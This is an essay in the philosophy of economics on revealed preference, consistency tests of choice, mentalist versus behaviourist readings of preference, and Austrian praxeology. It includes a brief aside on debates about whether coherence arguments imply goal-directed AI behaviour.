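Two statements contradict each other if they can't both be true. Leaving one apple and taking another are actions, and they conflict only if we assume something about the guest's aims. Leaving the last apple was a mistake if all she wanted was to eat fruit, but not if she also wanted to be polite.

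Sometimes a longer menu changes what the chooser believes. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The mathematician Duncan Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a similar case in 1957. A customer in an unfamiliar restaurant can have steak or fish, and orders fish. When the waiter mentions that snails and frog's legs are also available, the customer switches to steak. He thinks that only good restaurants serve snails and frog's legs, and that a mediocre one would ruin a steak.

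Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish these cases from that of the apple. The customer cares about the quality of the steak, which we can describe without mentioning the rest of the menu, and he uses the menu only as evidence about that quality. The guest cares about not taking the last apple, and we can't describe that without mentioning what else is in the basket. They also cite a case from Gaertner and Xu in which someone reads the government's newspaper when many papers are available, but stops reading newspapers when the government bans all but its own and one that is fairly friendly to it. He is protesting against how the government narrowed the choice.

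### The top file

We can also be wrong about which options a person is choosing between. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives the example of a man who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, piled alphabetically, and chooses A. He ignores what is in the files and always takes the one on top, but an observer concludes that he prefers A to B.

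If there are more candidates and the piles are always alphabetical, this man will look consistent. He will choose A whenever A applies, B whenever B applies and A doesn't, and so on, which fits a ranking of the candidates. If someone shuffles the files first, the same habit will produce choices that fit no ranking of candidates, though they will still fit a ranking of positions in the pile, with the top first. So whether he seems consistent depends on whether we treat his options as people or as positions.

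Passing the test doesn't show that someone is choosing well, either. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person whose choices always minimise his own happiness, perhaps because he follows a bad rule of thumb. A ranking fits his choices perfectly, but it is the reverse of his own preferences, as with the woman who may have been trying to lose at chess.

A person can choose methodically and still fail the test. Suppose a woman looking for a holiday resort rules out any resort if another on the menu has more stars and costs less, then picks the one she prefers from those left. She prefers the Cliff to the Grand and the Grand to the Bay, but the Bay has more stars than the Cliff and costs less. From all three, she takes the Grand, because the Bay rules out the Cliff. From the Grand and the Cliff alone, she takes the Cliff, which breaks contraction consistency.

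Rubinstein and Salant show that choices made in this two-step way must pass a different test. Suppose adding an option makes her switch from her previous pick to something other than the new option. She must then never choose that previous pick when the new option is available. Adding the Bay made her switch from the Cliff to the Grand, so she must never choose the Cliff when the Bay is available. Her choices can therefore refute the two-step explanation, just as other choices can refute a ranking. They can also reveal both steps, but we must already have this procedure in mind to know which test to apply.

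### Describing the options more finely

The usual repair is to redescribe the options. The guest can now take the last apple, take an apple and leave another, or take nothing, rather than simply choosing between "an apple" and "nothing". She would most like to take an apple and leave another, then to take nothing, and would least like to take the last apple. Both of her choices fit this ranking. Contraction consistency no longer applies to the apple, because "the last apple" was not on the larger menu.

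Bhattacharyya and colleagues generalize this repair. They treat taking an apple from one basket and taking an apple from another as the same option if the two choices are alike in every respect that matters to the guest. If she cares only about whether an apple is the last one, then taking one of two apples is the same option as taking one of three. Her choices can still be inconsistent under this description. If she took an apple from a basket of two but nothing from a basket of three, she would violate contraction consistency, and her manners wouldn't explain it.

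If we include the whole menu in the description of each option, however, "an apple from a basket of two" and "an apple from a basket of three" become different options, and no option appears on more than one menu. Consistency conditions apply to choices from different menus that share options, so, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out, breaking them becomes logically impossible.

Bossert and Suzumura change the menus rather than the options. They represent a norm as a list of options that the chooser may not take from particular menus. Her choices are rational if a single ranking explains what she picks from the options the norm permits. This handles the apple example, but it assumes that she never breaks the norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might well take the last mango, even though he would leave the last pear.

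This approach can also become trivial. Bossert and Suzumura allow any list of forbidden options that leaves at least one permitted option on each menu. We could therefore explain any choices by supposing that a norm forbade everything the person didn't pick. To avoid this, we need an independent reason to think she accepts the norm.

The general repair needs the same kind of information. We can separate the last apple from other apples only if we know or guess that the guest cares about the difference. A consistency test therefore checks two assumptions together: that we have described the options in terms of what matters to the chooser, and that her choices between them are consistent. If she fails, at least one assumption is false, but we can't tell which from the failure. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think the most an economist can conclude is that the choices are incoherent if the description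 of the options is correct and complete. They accept neither that a failure proves irrationality nor that a hidden concern must always explain it.

### A utility function for every policy

Something similar happens with policies if we let utilities depend on everything that has happened. Take any deterministic policy, meaning one that always gives a single action and never a mixture of probabilities. For each complete history of observations and actions, define

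U(history) = 1 if every action in it is the one the policy gives at that point, and 0 otherwise.

The policy maximises the expected value of U, whatever the agent believes about the world:

1. If the agent follows the policy, every history that could result agrees with the policy, whatever she observes along the way. Her utility is certain to be 1, so her expected utility is also 1.
2. No history has a utility above 1, so no other policy can have an expected utility above 1.

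Any policy with some chance of leading to a different action scores less than 1.

Suppose Anna takes her umbrella when the forecast is cloudy, but not when it is sunny or rainy. In the earlier forecast example, the probability of rain was about 0.08 after a sunny forecast, 0.35 after a cloudy one and 0.72 after a rainy one. If her utilities depend only on whether it rains and whether she has the umbrella, the advantage of taking it changes linearly with the probability of rain, so it can't be positive at 0.35 and negative at both 0.08 and 0.72. With those beliefs, her policy makes sense only if she is indifferent to taking the umbrella whatever the forecast. But if her utilities can depend on the whole history, the policy makes sense if we assign 1 to each history in which she takes the umbrella on cloudy mornings and on no others, and 0 to all other histories.

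This utility function doesn't help us predict anything, because it copies Anna's policy and we have to know what she would do before we can write it down. If we have seen her on sunny and cloudy mornings but never on a rainy one, we could write one such function on which she takes the umbrella when the forecast is rainy and another on which she leaves it.

The result also affects the argument that circular preferences are irrational because a trader could exploit them. Suppose someone will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana. She ends up with the banana she started with and is three pence poorer. She is worse off if she cares only about her fruit and her money, but if she also enjoys swapping, the swaps may be worth three pence to her.

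People who study advanced AI have argued over how much this matters. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the research group AI Impacts gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground. We can describe it as maximising a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it actually does. The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point to argue that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts also accepts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, that any history of behaviour is compatible with coherence. Coherence rules out some behaviour only if we restrict what the agent's utilities can depend on.

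### Broome's limit on new descriptions

The philosopher John Broome proposed a restriction of this kind in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His example is Maurice, who chooses staying at home over a trip to Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. These choices go in a circle. Maurice explains that staying at home would look cowardly if he had turned down mountaineering to do it. If we separate staying at home instead of going to Rome from staying at home instead of mountaineering, his preferences form a ranking:

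1. staying at home instead of going to Rome;
2. going to Rome;
3. mountaineering;
4. staying at home instead of mountaineering.

In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) explains Broome's worry that transitivity is an empty requirement if we may always split outcomes like this. Broome suggests two ways to prevent that. The first counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets us separate the outcomes anyway, but requires Maurice to be indifferent between them unless such a difference exists. Suppose it is irrational to care about looking cowardly. Under the first rule, the two ways of staying at home are the same outcome, so Maurice's preferences go in a circle. Under the second, he violates the indifference requirement by ranking one of them first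 and the other last.

Either rule requires a judgement about which preferences are rational, and we can't get that judgement from Maurice's choices. For example, we can't tell from a list of his holidays whether the fear of looking cowardly is a good reason to go up a mountain. The rules also require more than Bhattacharyya and colleagues do, because Broome wants to know what it is rational for the chooser to care about, while they ask the psychological question of what she actually cares about. To predict Maurice's next holiday, it is enough to know that he fears looking cowardly, whether or not he should.

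Broome knew that his rules required more than consistency, and he used this to argue against a view inspired by David Hume. On this view, rationality requires our preferences to be consistent with each other but never forbids a particular preference. The view is therefore incompatible with both of Broome's rules, because both forbid Maurice from having certain preferences. Broome concluded that, without such a rule, the view has to allow any pattern of preferences among the things people can actually choose between.

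James Dreier tried to defend the Humean view by asking whether Maurice would rather stay at home, having turned down Rome, than go mountaineering. If so, the circumstances in which he stays at home matter to him, and Dreier accepts his choices as rational. This test doesn't require us to judge whether his fear is reasonable. But no ordinary choice could reveal this preference, because if Maurice could go mountaineering, staying at home would mean turning that down too.

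Mamou argues that Dreier's test also gives the wrong answer for someone like "Mauricette", who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to staying at home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem reasonable, yet there may be no circumstances in which she prefers staying at home to the mountains. Dreier could ask her about every such comparison, but she would then have to consider a great many choices that nobody could offer her.

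Mamou answers that decision theory assumes a description already includes everything relevant to the agent, and doesn't specify which descriptions are legitimate. That seems to me the right account of decision theory's role, but we then need another theory to supply the descriptions. Decision theorists normally use very fine-grained descriptions, and Thoma doubts that these match the attitudes we cite in everyday explanations.

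### Recording the conditions of choice

Another response is to collect more information about each choice without asking what the chooser is thinking. Rubinstein and Salant recommend recording the order of the options when an observer can see it, as on a restaurant menu or a shopping website. Suppose a woman buying a laptop takes the first one on the page that is good enough, or the last one if none is. If we ignore the order, she seems indifferent between all the laptops that are good enough, since she sometimes buys one and sometimes another. Her choices satisfy the weak axiom once we allow for ties. If we also record the order, we can predict which of them she will buy.

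In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel used a similar idea to judge what is better for people whose choices don't fit a single ranking. They recorded each choice with its "ancillary conditions", such as the order of the options, the default or the time of day. Their main rule ranks x above y if the person sometimes has both available but never chooses y when x is available, under any of the recorded conditions. If the man with the files picks A when A is on top and B when B is on top, the rule ranks neither candidate above the other. If he never picks B when A is available, whatever the order, A ranks higher.

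As with Anna's choices under contraction consistency, this ranking can't go in a circle if the record covers every menu, because the person has to pick something when all the options in the circle are available. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the circle by leaving some pairs of options unranked, and the more a person's choices vary with the conditions, the fewer pairs they can rank.

We still have to decide what counts as a condition and what belongs to the option. If we treat the presence of a second apple as a condition, the dinner guest sometimes takes an apple and sometimes takes nothing, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. If we instead describe the options as "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when another is left", the rule ranks taking nothing above the first and below the second.

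Bernheim and Rangel also allow economists to leave out choices that people made by mistake, for example because they misread a label. This can settle some of the missing comparisons, but economists need evidence about what people noticed or understood, as well as what they chose, to identify the mistakes.

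## Are preferences mental states or summaries of choice?

Some economists think economics should not use evidence about what people notice or understand. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this position in "The case for mindless economics" (2008), which revived an old dispute about what "preference" refers to in an economic model.

Behaviourists about preference hold that a preference in a model is only a pattern of actual or possible choices, while mentalists hold that it is a real mental state that helps to cause choices. Both views are about "preference" as a technical term. As Beck (2024) points out in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, a behaviourist economist can tell a waiter she prefers red wine to white and mean that she likes it more, provided she remembers that the word means something else in her work. Many economists are behaviourists in this narrow sense,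 but most philosophers of economics have been mentalists.

### Mindless economics

Dietrich and List find three claims about economic science in Gul and Pesendorfer's essay:

- Evidence: economists should test their theories only against people's choices.
- Meaning: the content of a theory is just what it implies about choices, so theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent.
- Method: a theory should represent choice behaviour, ideally by describing people as maximising something.

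Dietrich and List trace these claims to four errors. One is to assume that the evidence available to a science is fixed. Physicists once treated the Higgs boson as purely theoretical, but better instruments have since allowed them to detect it indirectly. Economists could likewise come to use what people say, or how their bodies react. The economist John Harsanyi had already suggested in 1955 that we have two indicators of other people's utility, their choices and their expressions of satisfaction. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, goes further and argues that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, because it has content that no choice procedure could reveal. An economist can still think that brain scans currently add little to a record of purchases, but that is a judgement about their usefulness and could change as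 scanners improve.

Another error is to confuse the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists, for example, study broken pots to learn about the people who used them. A related error is to infer that something doesn't exist because we can't observe it. Even if choices were economists' only evidence, we would have to assume that nothing unobservable exists to conclude that only choices are real. Linguists don't make that assumption. Noam Chomsky and his followers noticed that children learning to speak hardly ever make certain grammatical mistakes that random trial and error would produce, and took this as evidence of innate mental structures that nobody has seen.

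The remaining error concerns the claim about method, and Dietrich and List call it the "maximization dogma". The example of the woman who chose a holiday resort in two steps shows why we might reject this dogma. We can predict her choices from her procedure, even though no single ranking fits them.

Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists shouldn't try to replace decision theory with brain science. They think this supports mentalism, because we describe minds at a higher level than neurons. Someone can go to a café because they want coffee, even if no neuroscientist could ever neatly describe that want in terms of brain cells.

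These replies remove some reasons for being a behaviourist about preference, but they don't show that the view is false. An economist could accept every kind of evidence and still use "preference" only for a pattern of choices, like the market researcher who asked Anna about raincoats. Philosophers have therefore relied mainly on two other arguments, one about beliefs and one about causes.

### A spoonful of wasabi

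Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado cream. If we conclude from this that she prefers to eat wasabi by the spoonful, we will expect her to do it again, and she almost certainly won't. The philosophers Alexander Rosenberg and Daniel Hausman argued from cases like this that preferences can't be identical with choices. If they were, we could infer Sam's preference from her choice alone, but we also need to know what she believed.

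In *Preferences*, Guala describes two men who make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he thinks Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vince thinks both are open and goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it. Samuelson could ignore such cases because he assumed that his shoppers knew exactly what they were buying.

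The argument also applies to models that represent beliefs separately. Suppose Anna's probability for rain falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and her utilities stay the same as in the original umbrella table. Leaving the umbrella at home now scores 6 and taking it scores 5, so her choice changes. If her utilities merely described her choices, they would have changed too.

A behaviourist can reply that beliefs are part of the circumstances in which people choose. Preferring falafel to kebab then means choosing the falafel in circumstances that include believing it is falafel. Guala thinks this reply is perfectly sensible but defeats the behaviourist's purpose, which was to avoid psychological concepts. Defining beliefs by choices as well wouldn't help, because we can infer beliefs from choices only if we already know something about what the person wants, as Clara and Dora's bets on the weather showed.

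Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of the argument. Economists do need to take account of beliefs, but only to describe the options correctly. Beck sets out the two conditions that she places on these descriptions:

1. They should be consistent with what the agent believes about her options, as long as those beliefs are consistent with each other.
2. They should include any feature she perceives that makes a difference to her choices, meaning that in some situation she would choose one way if she believed the feature was present and another way if she believed it was absent.

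On this account, Sam chose a spoonful of what she took to be avocado cream, and we have no reason to expect her to choose wasabi. The dinner guest declined what she believed was the last apple. We have to know that she believed this, but not whether she declined out of politeness, superstition or fear of her host. Her preference is still a pattern of choices, but the options are now described as she sees them.

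Beck objects to the second condition. A belief about the apple changes the guest's choice because she cares whether she is taking the last one. Thoma's condition therefore picks out exactly the features that the guest's preferences respond to. The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli had proposed describing options by these same features. Beck concludes that Thoma has only renamed information about motives.

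This seems too quick. If we tell the guest that there are more apples in the kitchen and she then takes one, we learn that the belief matters to her choice, but not why. Fumagalli and Thoma may end up with the same descriptions, but Thoma's behaviourist doesn't have to explain them. Beck is right that this leaves out something we would like to have, an explanation of why the guest responds to the number of apples and not to the colour of the bowl. But a behaviourist may not have set out to explain that.

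The argument from belief is therefore strongest against Gul and Pesendorfer's claim about evidence. Economists who want to predict what Sam will eat have to find out, or assume, what she thinks is on the spoon. The argument is weaker as a case about what "preference" must mean, because Thoma can accept the point about evidence and keep her definition.

### Can a pattern of choices cause a choice?

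Mentalists argue that economists can't mean mere patterns of choice when they talk about preferences, because economists often cite preferences as causes of choices, and nothing can cause itself. Suppose an economist says that a woman ordered the vegetarian dish because she preferred it. If her preference is simply her choice, the economist has said only that she ordered it because she ordered it. The argument is primarily about explanation, and it bears on meaning only if economists really do intend to give causes when they mention preferences.

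Behaviourists can reply that not every explanation has to give a cause. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that they should adopt a "unificationist" account, on which we explain facts by bringing many of them under a few general patterns. A single ranking of ten options, for example, covers a person's choices from more than a thousand menus. On this account, seeing that one ranking fits all those choices helps us understand them, even if the ranking didn't cause them.

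This view has some merit, because finding such a ranking teaches us something real about a person. However, the same pattern fit the umbrella records of both Anna, who trusted the forecast, and her brother Ben, who acted from habit. The pattern therefore leaves out the most interesting part of why each of them took an umbrella.

Other defenders try to show that patterns of choice can be causes after all. Beck credits this defence to the philosophers Carl Craver and Anna Alexandrova, and to Vredenburgh. It uses an interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must change only X and cut it off from whatever normally determines it. On this account, perhaps one choice in a pattern could cause another.

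Beck tests the idea on von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, by which someone who prefers coffee to tea also prefers a gamble on coffee to the same gamble on tea. The behaviourist has to hold that if we changed this person's choice between the drinks, her choice between the gambles would change too. But a proper intervention would leave alone everything inside her that usually produces her choices. Beck mentions the lemonade vendor in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, who keeps reaching for his own hat and ending up with a different one. Suppose our coffee drinker reaches for the coffee and, by some similar trick, ends up holding tea. She likes coffee as much as before, so she will still pick the gamble on coffee. Her two choices go together because something in her causes both.

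A behaviourist could insist that any intervention on the choice between the drinks also changes the state that produced it. Beck then asks how this differs from saying that the preference is the state, and the behaviourist has no obvious answer.

Beck thinks a different version, from the philosopher Christopher Clarke, is more plausible. As Beck describes it, saying that someone prefers X to Y just means that she would choose X in certain circumstances where Y is available. A preference is then a relation between an input (the circumstances) and an output (the choice). On this account, when economists seem to treat a preference as a cause, they mean that a change in the circumstances would change the choice. For instance, Tony usually eats at Vesuvio but would go elsewhere if it charged five dollars more for his favourite pizza.

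Beck accepts that circumstances cause choices and that we can rewrite some theories in terms of circumstances instead of preferences. According to Cristina Bicchieri's theory of social norms, people who follow a norm have a conditional preference. They prefer to comply if they expect others to comply and think others expect them to. A behaviourist can say instead that they comply only in circumstances that include these expectations. But expectations are psychological states, so the rewritten theory still includes psychological states.

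The rewriting also makes some evidence puzzling. Guala imagines that neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will give, and regrets that the fair won't take place. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give whatever the neighbours did. Tony's regret suggests that he would contribute if he expected others to. Mentalists can easily explain why, since the regret and the willingness to give both come from his wanting the fair to happen. Behaviourists could wait until the neighbours start giving and see what each man does. They could even notice that people who express regret tend to give later, but mentalists had a reason to expect that correlation before anyone observed it.

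In a later paper, *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* (2024), Vredenburgh gives three conditions under which preferences in the behaviourist's sense explain choices well as causes:

- different underlying processes could produce the same preferences;
- we can't separate the agent's own preferences from the environment that produces the behaviour;
- the environment is a significant cause of the behaviour.

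Markets often seem to be like this. Bronars's random shopper splits her budget of 10 between apples and pears by chance. On average she buys 5 kilos of apples when they cost 1 a kilo, and 2.5 when they cost 2. She isn't pursuing anything, but her average purchases fall as the price rises because her budget buys less. If a town's shoppers buy fewer apples after a price rise, we may not need to know what goes on in their heads. Sam's case is different because the same spoon of wasabi in the same restaurant would have had no effect on a diner who recognised the paste.

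### Coffee on an ordinary day

In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma also attacks mentalism directly. Mentalists usually defend their view by saying that decision theory refines our everyday explanations, in which beliefs and desires cause actions. Thoma argues that the preferences in decision theory are the wrong kind of thing to appear in those explanations.

In her example, a woman drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste of coffee to the taste of tea. The next day she has an important meeting and drinks tea, because she thinks it will make her less nervous. Two ordinary desires, for a pleasant taste and for steady nerves, explain what she did. But no ranking of "coffee" and "tea" fits both days, so we have to describe the options more finely, as we did with Anna's umbrella:

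- on a day without an important meeting, she prefers coffee to tea;
- on a day with an important meeting, she prefers tea to coffee.

If her choice also depends on whether she is late, or whether there will be enough coffee left for her flatmate, the descriptions of the options have to include those facts. Each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of options. With ten of them, the two drinks become 2,048 options, even though a few desires might explain all her choices.

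Thoma doubts that the woman has attitudes as detailed as this. On the ordinary day she thinks about taste and never considers meetings. If there had been a meeting, she would have remembered it and it would have affected her choice, but that doesn't mean she formed a preference for coffee-on-a-day-without-a-meeting. This is a problem for Hausman, who defines a preference as a "total comparative evaluation", a judgement about which option is better that takes everything relevant into account. It is also a problem for Bradley, who treats preferences as judgements. Thoma finds little evidence in psychology or in our own experience that people usually make such detailed judgements before they choose.

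Functionalists don't require conscious judgements. They hold that a mental state's kind depends on what causes it and what it causes in combination with other states, not on what it is made of. Dietrich and List argue on this basis that preferences are mental states because they motivate people, as desires do. Thoma replies that finely described preferences don't play the part that desires play in everyday explanations. We say that the woman drank coffee because she likes the taste, without mentioning meetings that weren't going to happen.

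On Thoma's view, decision theory helps with everyday explanations only indirectly. If we find that this woman's choice of drink varies with her meetings, we can look for a desire that explains it. We can do this just as well if we treat her preferences as summaries of choice, and we then assume less about her mind. The summaries also apply more widely. People act from habit, impulse or a sense of duty as well as after long reflection, and scientists have applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. The same model can cover all of them if we treat their psychology as a "black box" and ignore how it works.

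Thoma's argument concerns both explanation and meaning. It is no objection to asking people about their meetings, and someone who agrees with her might do so to describe the options properly.

### What functionalists can leave open

Beck replies that functionalists can use black boxes too. A functionalist has to hold that something in the agent plays the role of a preference, but doesn't have to know what it is or how it works. Different processes can play that role in different people, or in pigeons. So functionalists can also apply decision theory widely, avoid relying on disputed psychological theories and keep economics separate from brain science. Thoma counted these as advantages of behaviourism, but they don't favour it over functionalism.

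In the coffee and tea example, Beck asks why everyday talk about desires should specify the role of a preference. Functionalists commonly let scientific theories specify the roles of mental states. Clarke has also pointed out that everyday concepts are often too vague to specify these roles, since it's unclear what role belongs to the desire that "the government" should do more about climate change. Beck suggests that economic theory could specify the role instead. The woman's preference would then be the whole process that leads her to drink coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings. Parts of this process may be unconscious, and parts may be idle on a day without meetings, but the process still exists.

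Thoma anticipated this move and thinks it adds nothing. If a person's preference for coffee is whatever process made her choose it, then saying she chose coffee because she preferred it only means that something made her choose it. Beck answers that this would count equally against mentalists who believe in conscious evaluations. According to Hausman, people choose what they rank highest, all things considered. Citing the ranking therefore adds very little to our understanding of a single choice, even when the person has consciously formed it. Thoma's objection would thus apply to any explanation of choices by preferences, including those that use Beck's kind of preference.

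He thinks economists do better at explaining large sets of choices. When we assign someone a utility function and a set of probabilities, we rule out every inner mechanism that couldn't have produced the whole set. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call this a "program explanation". We learn that one of several possible causes was present, but not which one.

Beck illustrates this by supposing that we observe the woman only on days without important meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would then fit everything we have seen. It adequately summarises her actual choices but wrongly describes what produces them, because it rules out the mechanism that would make her choose tea before a meeting.

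However, this argument works only against behaviourists who limit preferences to actual choices. Thoma also includes the choices people would make, and this woman would choose tea before a meeting, so the simple utility function is wrong on Thoma's account as well. Beck can still ask what makes it true that the woman would choose tea. The answer is presumably something inside her, and Thoma can agree that it exists without calling it a preference. The two philosophers could then make the same predictions about the woman's drinks and still disagree about what "preference" refers to. Beck's usage gives researchers more encouragement to find out how the internal process works.

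### One disposition, several mechanisms

Guala thinks preferences are dispositions, not behaviour or, in general, mental states. Something has a disposition if its causal properties lead it to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Salt's solubility, for example, is its disposition to dissolve in water. If someone tells us a vase is fragile, we know to handle it with care, even if we don't know what happens inside the material when it breaks. Similarly, we can know that Tony prefers one restaurant to another without knowing how he decides.

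The circumstances that set off a preference include the person's beliefs, so Guala agrees with Hausman that behaviourism fails. But the mechanism behind the disposition may vary. In another of his examples, Tony fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has since refused it three times. Once, the thought of it turned his stomach. Another time, he felt fine but remembered the illness and decided against it. The last time, he refused from habit, without thinking. We can correctly say he had the same preference each time.

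All of Tony's mechanisms are psychological, but Guala argues that some mechanisms are not. He compares a car buyer with a university committee that has to appoint a lecturer. The table gives the rankings in each case, best first.

| Car buyer's criterion | Cars | Committee member | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X, Y, Z | Member 1 | Smith, Jones, Brown |
| Speed | Z, X, Y | Member 2 | Brown, Smith, Jones |
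| Price | Y, Z, X | Member 3 | Jones, Brown, Smith |

To save effort, the buyer compares the cars in pairs and picks whichever is better on more criteria. She picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. University rules require the committee to compare the candidates in pairs by majority vote. It picks Smith over Jones, Jones over Brown, and Brown over Smith. Both sets of choices form a cycle, but for different reasons. We might help the buyer by presenting the cars differently or getting her to weigh the criteria. Neither change would help the committee, because each member already has a consistent ranking. The university would have to change its voting procedure to remove the committee's cycle.

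Guala therefore separates explaining choices by preferences from explaining the preferences themselves. Psychology usually explains people's preferences, while rules may explain a committee's and engineering explains a robot's. Psychological evidence is still relevant to economists, because the more they know about the mechanism behind a disposition, the better they can predict how it will affect choices in new circumstances.

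A functionalist could reply that a committee's preferences are mental states too, since they play the right role, and Christian List and Philip Pettit have defended the idea that groups can have minds of this sort. Guala thinks this would be useful only if a single science of the mind could explain the preferences of people, committees, robots and hermit crabs (which are more reluctant to abandon a good shell than a poor one when they receive electric shocks), and he doubts that there will be one. But functionalists define mental states by their roles so that the mechanisms can differ. Guala concedes that the dispute is partly about words. His examples do show that an economist can fit a utility function to an agent without showing that the agent's psychology explains it.

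### Explaining and advising

The right interpretation may also depend on how we use the theory. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) argues that mentalism is preferable for describing how people choose, but that we can't do without behaviourism for saying how they should choose. This is surprising, because an adviser seems to need to know what the person wants.

The example of Anna's umbrella suggests one reason to agree with him. Suppose her utilities measure how strongly she desires each outcome, with getting wet at 0, being dry but encumbered at 5, and being dry and unencumbered at 10, so that the second is exactly halfway between the other two. We offer her a choice between being dry but encumbered for certain and a fair coin toss between the other two outcomes. Both options have an expected utility of 5, but Anna would rather have the certain outcome because she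 dislikes risk. A mentalist adviser who tells her to be indifferent has to explain why she should care only about the average strength of her desires.

If we instead construct her utilities from her preferences between lotteries, we assign the middle outcome a utility above 5, and her caution is no longer a mistake. The advice to maximise expected utility now means only that her preferences should satisfy the axioms. We still have to defend the axioms, but not a rule for averaging desires.

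Advice of this kind has limits, though. Suppose Anna's preferences between simple bets imply that she should carry the umbrella, but she prefers to leave it at home. To satisfy the axioms, she has to change her mind about either the bets or the umbrella, but the axioms don't determine which. She would probably decide by considering how likely she thinks rain is and how much she minds getting wet.

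## What do praxeologists object to in both models?

To advise Anna, we constructed utilities from several of her preferences. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises and his American follower Murray Rothbard rejected such constructions, whether economists treat them as summaries of choice or as measurements of attitudes. They wanted economists to deduce their theories from a single premise, that people act on purpose. Mises called this science praxeology.

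### Purposes without measurements

In "Acting Man", a chapter of his treatise *Human Action* (1949), Mises defines action as purposeful behaviour. A reflex is not an action, but doing nothing is one if the person could have intervened. To act, a person must feel uneasy, imagine a state of affairs that would suit her better, and expect that her behaviour can remove or at least reduce the uneasiness. When Anna takes her umbrella, she dislikes the thought of getting wet, pictures herself arriving dry, and believes the umbrella will keep the rain off.

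Mises therefore presupposes desires and beliefs, as Bayesians do. But he doesn't assign them strengths, and he leaves psychologists to explain where they come from. By his definition of action, a murderer who obeys an unconscious urge acts just as much as one who plans the crime for months.

He also holds that action is always rational, which makes the phrase "rational action" redundant. He argues that nobody can judge another person's ultimate aims, because a critic who calls them irrational is only saying what the critic would want in that person's place. Strong emotion doesn't make an action irrational either. An angry man finds his goal more attractive and its drawbacks less serious than he would when calm, but he still weighs one against the other, so the threat of severe punishment can deter him.

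Everyone who acts is rational in Mises's sense, but in the other models people can fail to be rational. The fruit shopper did so by breaking GARP, and Anna would if she left her umbrella at home even though her own beliefs and aims favoured taking it.

### What Mises deduces

In the Mises Institute's *The Mises Reader Unabridged*, Mises argues that anyone who grasps the concept of action also grasps value, wealth, exchange, price and cost, because the concept implies them. For example, anyone who acts takes one thing and gives up another, and what she gives up is the cost.

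The law of diminishing marginal utility, which says that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, is a little harder to account for. Wysocki (2024), in *Rejoinder to Block on indifference*, gives the example of someone with three apples and three uses for them. He most wants to eat one, then to give one to a friend, then to throw one as far as he can.

| Apples he has | What he can do | What he must forgo if he loses one |
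|---|---|---|
| 3 | eat, give, throw | throwing |
| 2 | eat, give | giving |
| 1 | eat | eating |

The more apples someone has, the less important the use that depends on the last one. Rothbard (1956) points out in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that this law of diminishing marginal utility assumes people put the first units to their most valuable uses, not that they get tired of apples. It also assumes that each use takes one unit. If someone's favourite use for eggs is an omelette that needs three, the third egg may be worth more to her than the second, and the law holds only if we count eggs in threes.

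Rothbard thinks that such conclusions are certain and that no historical event could confirm or refute them. Physicists, he argues, can isolate simple facts in a laboratory but have to guess at the laws behind them. Economists can't isolate facts this way, but they know for certain from the start that people act on purpose, and whatever follows from that is certain too.

The economist Alan Sweezy had attacked a similar statement, that each individual acts as he desires. If we can discover desires only through actions, he argued, the statement reduces to "each individual acts as he acts". Rothbard replies that the statement does have content, because people have motives and the bodies that physicists study don't. This is a fair reply, but we learn from it only that Anna had some purpose, not which one or what she will do tomorrow. The utility function that assigned 1 to every history in which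 she followed her policy had the same defect.

Austrians study what people actually want and believe separately, in a field Mises called "thymology" (Megger, 2024, *Demonstrated preference in the Austrian economic analysis*). To understand why Henry VIII renounced obedience to the Pope, for example, a historian has to learn about his character, situation and goals. Mises accepted that such knowledge is never certain, so a prediction about a particular person can't have the certainty that Rothbard claims for the laws.

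### One choice at a time

Rothbard held that an actual choice demonstrates what the person preferred at that moment. If a man spends an hour at a concert when he could have seen a film, he ranked the concert higher. Rothbard called this "demonstrated preference" and placed it between two errors. One is "psychologizing", which treats preference scales as if they existed apart from real action. The other is behaviourism, which removes motives from economics.

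In Dietrich and List's terms, Rothbard is close to mentalism about what preferences are, but at least as strict as Gul and Pesendorfer about evidence. He rejects questionnaires because people value things differently when they talk than when they choose, and because they may lie. Mises observed that a man can prefer sunshine to rain without being able to change the weather, so some preferences never show in action. In the essay's conclusion, Rothbard restricts economics to preferences that show in action.

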